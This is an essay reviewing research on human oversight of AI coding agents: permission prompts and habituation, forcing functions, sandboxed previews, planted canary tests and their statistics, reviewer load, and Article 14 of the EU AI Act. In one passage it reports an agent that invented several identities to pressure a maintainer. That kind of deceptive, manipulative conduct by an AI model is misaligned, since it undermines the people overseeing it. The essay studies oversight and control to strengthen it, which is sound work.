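Users can also decide before the agent starts which sandbox it runs in, what it may touch, and which actions are forbidden outright. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, even if the user asks during the session. A user who still wants to send them has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. This limits what users can permit with a quick yes, but they are unlikely to take those extra steps just to dismiss a prompt.

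It is hard to get people to state their limits. Yang and colleagues took the limits they tested from the benchmark's answer key, so these were complete and correct, and they didn't test partial or mistaken ones. Yan's participants mostly avoided committing themselves when they had the chance. But a limit for one task, such as "only my own files, and only in the test folder", is much easier to write than a rule about every future deletion. An agent could ask for such a limit before it starts work, when the user is still thinking about the task and has no half-finished job waiting on the answer. No one has tested whether users would answer that question more carefully than a permission prompt.

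## Designing prompts and testing whether they are still read

Sandboxes and automated reviewers reduce the number of requests that reach a person, but some still do. A better prompt can help an overseer who has stopped reading. It helps much less when the overseer has read the request, dislikes it and wants the conversation to end, because that person needs an easier way to refuse.

### Forcing attention to the key fact

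In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested dialogs that draw people's eyes to the one piece of text that matters. They paid online workers to review three games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which asked people to install a browser plug-in. 2,277 people saw one of the versions of the install dialog, which named the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft".

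Some versions only changed how the publisher's name looked. Others disabled the "install" option until people had waited, swiped the pointer across the name or retyped it. People could always refuse immediately.

In a separate experiment, people answered the same dialog box repeatedly, as fast as they could. After about 22 repeats, the text changed to an instruction to press the other button.

| Dialog | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from Microsoft | Noticed the changed text at once |
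|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 63% | 13% |
| Yellow text on black | 39% | 65% | 20% |
| Moving highlight and a short wait | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Swipe across the text | 36% | 56% | 58% |
| Retype the text | 32% | 60% | 74% |

Yellow text worked well on people seeing it for the first time, but hardly at all once they were used to the box. The designs that made people wait or act kept much more of their effect.

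The 2013 experiment had no group that saw the dialog only a few times, so it couldn't measure how much attention had faded. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues added one in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). With an ordinary dialog, repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Repetition also weakened some of the attention-drawing designs, but not the two that forced people to interact with the changed text.

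That is the best evidence that a prompt can resist habituation, though the sessions lasted only a few minutes. An overseer who retypes a folder name forty times a day for a month may learn to copy the letters without thinking. The habituation experiments may also overstate the benefit, because the other button was disabled until the text changed, and people annoyed by the delays had more reason to try that button.

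#### What forced reading doesn't fix

Of the 31 people who retyped the fake publisher's name and installed the plug-in anyway, 23 could pick the name out of a list afterwards. With the ordinary dialog, only 9 of the 53 who installed it could. Retyping therefore greatly reduced installations by people who hadn't taken in the name, but many people read the name and still installed the plug-in. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the odd spelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. They were relying on a later safeguard, like an overseer who approves a deletion because there is probably a backup.

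Forcing people to act can also put them off harmless requests. In a smaller experiment, a game requested access either to a website cookie or to every file on the computer. Making people retype the request cut approvals for all files from 51% to 7%, but it also cut approvals for the cookie from 57% to 23%. Some people probably refused out of impatience rather than caution. Only about 30 people saw each retyping version, so the percentages are rough.

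The delay also adds up. People took a median of 37 seconds to work out the swipe the first time. With practice, this fell to under five seconds, including three or four for the swipe itself. A developer who answers 60 prompts a day would spend a tolerable three or four minutes swiping. Retyping takes the longest, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest it for cases where a mistake would be particularly severe.

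These designs also depend on knowing which fact to emphasise, because emphasising the wrong one would draw attention away from the one that matters. In an installation dialog, the obvious choice is the publisher. In a shell command, the danger may lie in a folder name, a web address or a single character. In the forbidden-workflow experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the fact that mattered was a rule the user had set earlier.

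### Showing effects instead of commands

Highlighting the command `python3 setup.py` wouldn't help, because its text doesn't reveal what the script does. A more useful prompt would show that the script deletes 400 files outside the project.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes Caper, a system that obtains this information by first running each command in a sandbox, from a saved state it can restore. Caper records what the command did and condenses the record into a short report. A model then compares the report with the user's task. If the model blocks the command, Caper undoes the effects and gives the agent a reason. On two benchmarks, Caper had a lower rate of harmful outcomes than six existing systems.

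The judge in those tests was a model, so they don't show that people would make better decisions with the same report. The closest evidence about people is indirect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspect diffs (lists of which lines changed) were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Overall care in reviewing code had no such association. Diffs may help by giving people something concrete to check, or the developers who inspect them may be more careful about actions anyway.

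A trial run in a sandbox also can't test every action. The sandbox can restore deleted files, but it can't take back an email or a payment, and a script may behave differently without network access. For such actions, the prompt would have to describe a predicted effect, which could be wrong.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also state whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings for actions that can't. They haven't tested this. This information would help overseers estimate *L*, the loss from a harmful action, but overseers might also start to treat "can be undone" as a reason to stop reading.

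### Requiring thought before an answer

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In one design, people chose before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to click to see it, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it.

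When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it in 48% of answers under these designs, compared with 64% when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The share of correct answers rose from 8% to 27%. People without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Overall accuracy at finding the ingredient barely changed, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. Together, these figures imply that forcing made people use the AI's correct suggestions slightly less, so that they were right on about 67% of those cases instead of 72%. Forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points when the suggestion was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right, so it would lower overall accuracy if fewer than about one suggestion in five were wrong. An agent's harmful requests are usually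 much rarer than that, so forcing thought on every permission prompt would cause many needless refusals. It makes most sense where missing one danger is far worse than refusing many safe requests.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The share of their answers that followed the AI's mistakes fell from 77% to 57%. For everyone else it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. A worn-out overseer doesn't want to think hard, and the experiment took only about 15 minutes, so it couldn't test whether the benefit lasts through a long day.

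The experiment addressed misplaced trust more than fatigue. A tool could adapt it to permission prompts by asking an overseer to name the folders a task should access before showing them the agent's request. Mitchell and colleagues propose this kind of pre-commitment, along with questions at high-stakes moments, such as which assumption an approval depends on.

#### Questions about plans

A plan lets the overseer judge many actions together, and users reject plans far more often than single commands. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking reviewers questions improves that judgement. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a realistic mistake. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another considered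 what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty responses, but they differed significantly only from the "what if" group, not from people who answered no questions. One adjusted analysis linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although that group accepted the most faulty responses. User satisfaction is evidently a poor guide to which questions work, and it isn't clear that any of these questions worked.

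Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A tool could ask again only when the agent departs from the approved plan. Among developers who told Wu and colleagues that they step in when agents change more than requested, 59% wanted the agent to check in before departing from its plan, compared with 34% of the rest.

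In batch review, the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes together, which makes related actions easier to evaluate. This suits only actions that can wait or be undone. People may also dislike waiting until the end. Salerno and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because an early mistake can otherwise force a restart.

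### Making refusal easier

None of these designs does much for an overseer who has seen the problem and wants to give in. Let *a* be the effort of approving a request, such as retyping a name. Refusing then pays if

*q* × *L* + *a* > *r*,

where *q* is the chance of harm, *L* the overseer's loss and *r* the cost of refusing. In the earlier example, the overseer expected to lose 12 minutes by approving a clean-up command and 30 minutes by refusing it. Retyping a folder name adds perhaps 15 seconds to *a*, which changes nothing. It would take 18 minutes of extra work to make refusal the quicker choice, and at that point the overseer would turn off the prompts. Lowering *r* is more promising.

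The simplest step is to let people refuse without giving a reason. Permission prompts often allow this already, but an agent that replies "Why not?" removes that benefit. No published experiment seems to have compared AI agents that ask for a reason with agents that don't. In the phone-search experiments by Schlund and colleagues, giving people words for refusing didn't clearly reduce compliance. Explaining a refusal can also save time by preventing further requests, so the best arrangement is probably an optional text box.

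Treating silence as a refusal has better support, though only from cookie notices, where nearly everyone left the boxes at their default settings. Most coding agents already wait for an answer before taking the action, but they also stop all other work, so the overseer loses time. An agent could instead treat ten minutes of silence as a refusal, continue with whatever doesn't depend on the action, and list at the end what it skipped. The overseer then wouldn't have to approve anything to be left alone. This would fail for tasks in which every later step depends on the refused one, and nobody appears to have tested how often that happens.

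Salerno and colleagues propose letting people rule out a whole approach, not just one command. This is also untested. It should help most when an overseer expects the agent to request a variation of a command they rejected.

An organisation could also send contested requests to a reviewer who never talks to the person or agent asking. The reviewer would see the action, the task and the evidence, but not the asker's argument. Anthropic already withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer for a similar reason. People comply in person partly because they anticipate the asker's reaction, so a remote reviewer should find it easier to refuse. There is no direct test of this with agents. The organisation would also need to stop the agent from contacting the reviewer, because one agent in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises invented several identities to pressure a maintainer.

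### Planted tests

A prompt that works in an experiment may stop working after a month of use. To find out, an organisation has to know how often its overseers refuse requests they should refuse. Real harmful requests are too rare and too hard to identify afterwards to measure this rate.

Airports test whether baggage screeners are still paying attention. On many X-ray machines, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners don't know which images are fake until they have made a decision, when the machine reveals the fake and records whether they caught it. Mitchell and colleagues propose the same kind of test for AI oversight, which they call "canaries". An organisation would plant known errors in an agent's output, and overseers who miss them could get a break, a different task or more training.

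A planted permission prompt has to be harmless whatever the overseer answers. Anthropic did this by replacing only the text of a prompt, so the dangerous command never ran. The request also has to look like something the agent might really ask. If every planted command deletes the whole disk, overseers will learn to look only for that.

Planted tests may improve attention as well as measure it, because they make harmful-looking requests less rare. If one of 1,000 real requests is harmful and the organisation adds ten planted ones, the share of requests that should be refused rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. But in the airport-security game described earlier, how often people spotted an item depended on how rare that particular item was, so planting harmful deletion requests may not help people notice data leaks.

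#### How many tests are enough

Suppose an overseer refuses 3 of 20 planted requests. The best estimate of their catch rate is 15%, but so few tests leave a wide margin. If the true catch rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of exactly *k* catches in *n* tests is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tests out of *n*. A standard 95% interval leaves out values of *p* that would make the result very surprising. If *p* were above about 38%, the chance of catching 3 or fewer would be under 2.5%. If *p* were below about 3%, the chance of catching 3 or more would be under 2.5%. The interval therefore runs from roughly 3% to 38%, which includes both an overseer who approves nearly everything and one who stops more than a third of the danger.

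Comparing overseers is just as hard. If one catches 3 of 20 tests and another catches 8 of 20, two equally good overseers would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. Narrowing the margin of error on one person's catch rate to five percentage points either way takes about 200 tests. At one test per working day, that is most of a year, by which time the agent and the prompts will have changed.

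A team of ten could collect 200 planted-test results in a month, but only 20 per person on average. Planted tests are therefore much better for judging a prompt design or a whole team than for ranking individuals. A single miss is weak evidence against an overseer, since even someone with a 90% catch rate has an 88% chance of missing at least one of 20 tests.

### Review time and other warning signs

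Review time is easier to measure because software can record it for every request. At a normal reading speed of about four words a second, a 40-word prompt takes ten seconds to read. Someone who approves it in one second hasn't read all of it. They may still have recognised a safe and familiar command, so a quick approval isn't always a bad one.

A long review time is even weaker evidence of whether the overseer read the prompt. Hossain's volunteers were not especially quick with a conventional prompt, yet they approved more than half of the unsafe requests. A prompt can also stay open while the overseer does something else.

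Changes over time are more informative than single clicks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also suggest tracking whether overseers disagree with the agent less as the overseers tire, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. A drop in disagreement could mean that the agent has improved rather than that overseers are paying less attention, so an organisation would need planted tests or an audit of past decisions to tell the difference.

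#### Surveillance and gaming

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the risk of workplace surveillance. They also acknowledge that all such monitoring is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim for it.

Overseers can achieve a high catch rate by refusing everything unfamiliar, and long review times by waiting before they click. If planted test requests have a recognisable style, overseers can catch them without checking anything else. They may also come to assume that every alarming request is a test, and so refuse a real attack without reporting it.

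Measuring both how many planted tests people catch and how many harmless requests they refuse makes the results harder to game. Someone who refuses everything would catch every test, but the same log would also show many refusals of harmless requests. Telling people about each planted test right after they answer it solves the reporting problem, because an alarming request that isn't followed by such a message must be real.

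The surveillance objection is harder to answer, because a log of decisions can be used to blame people as well as to investigate accidents. An organisation could report the results of planted tests only by team, which is also statistically sounder. Like airport screeners, overseers should know that the tests exist, even if they don't know when one is coming.

### Breaks, rotation and separate reviewers

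Mitchell and colleagues list six categories of measures. Three of them (friction, decision design and behaviour monitoring) concern the moment of approval or the records it leaves. The other three are training, working hours and the design of the overseer's role. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools can't replace organisational measures, because explanations and audit logs still rely on someone alert enough to use them. Breaks, rotation and planted tests don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the moment of approval, so they can still help when that judgement has declined.

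The evidence for breaks and rotation is thin. Swedish nurses rated calls much the same before and after breaks. Rotation might reduce habituation more, but people in the five-day warning study recovered only about half of their lost attention overnight. Moving to another agent with identical-looking prompts would probably not help much. New overseers also miss more until they learn what the agent is doing. Rotation seems most useful between different kinds of work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating between doing a task with and without AI, which would also maintain the skills overseers need to spot mistakes.

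The number of requests per hour matters more than the number of hours worked. If one person oversees ten agents and each agent asks for approval every two minutes, the overseer has 12 seconds per request, less than the 16 or so that Hossain's volunteers typically took. Breaks don't increase the time available for each request. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists failures of systems with many interacting agents, including oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene. An organisation could calculate this load in advance and limit the number of agents per overseer.

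A reviewer who doesn't benefit from the agent's work has one less reason to give in, but still needs time, knowledge and a clear job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), groups of participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. This is thorough, but it duplicates the AI's work and soon becomes impossible as the number of tests grows. Participants then proposed concentrating on cases where the AI was likely to be wrong or where an error mattered most, such as when a student had too few points to pass. A reviewer of agents' requests may need similar guidance about where to look.

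High stakes alone won't make people review requests carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

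The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. The Article also requires that they can remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

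Article 14 adds a requirement for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. The Act's preamble allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and suggests that automatically logging both verifications may be enough.

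If each person catches a share *c* of wrong matches and they judge independently, together they catch

1 − (1 − *c*)².

Two people who each catch 66% would catch 88% between them, while two who each catch 13.6% would catch only 25%. The benefit shrinks if the second person sees that the first has confirmed the match, or if each relies on the other to look carefully, and nobody can rule out either problem from a log that shows two clicks.

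Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and remote identification, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus moves those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to the developer approving `python3 setup.py` even after those dates.

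Article 14 doesn't mention fatigue. It sets no limit on how many decisions a person may face in an hour, requires no breaks, and doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. Automation bias is the only human weakness it names, but a worn-down overseer may approve a request without trusting the system. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar complaint about governance frameworks in general, which describe what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

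A regulator could still interpret the text as covering fatigue, because it requires effective oversight and a person who approves everything after fifty prompts isn't providing it. But a provider could argue that it has complied by supplying a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias. Results from planted tests would help settle the dispute by showing whether the people in charge were still catching problems.
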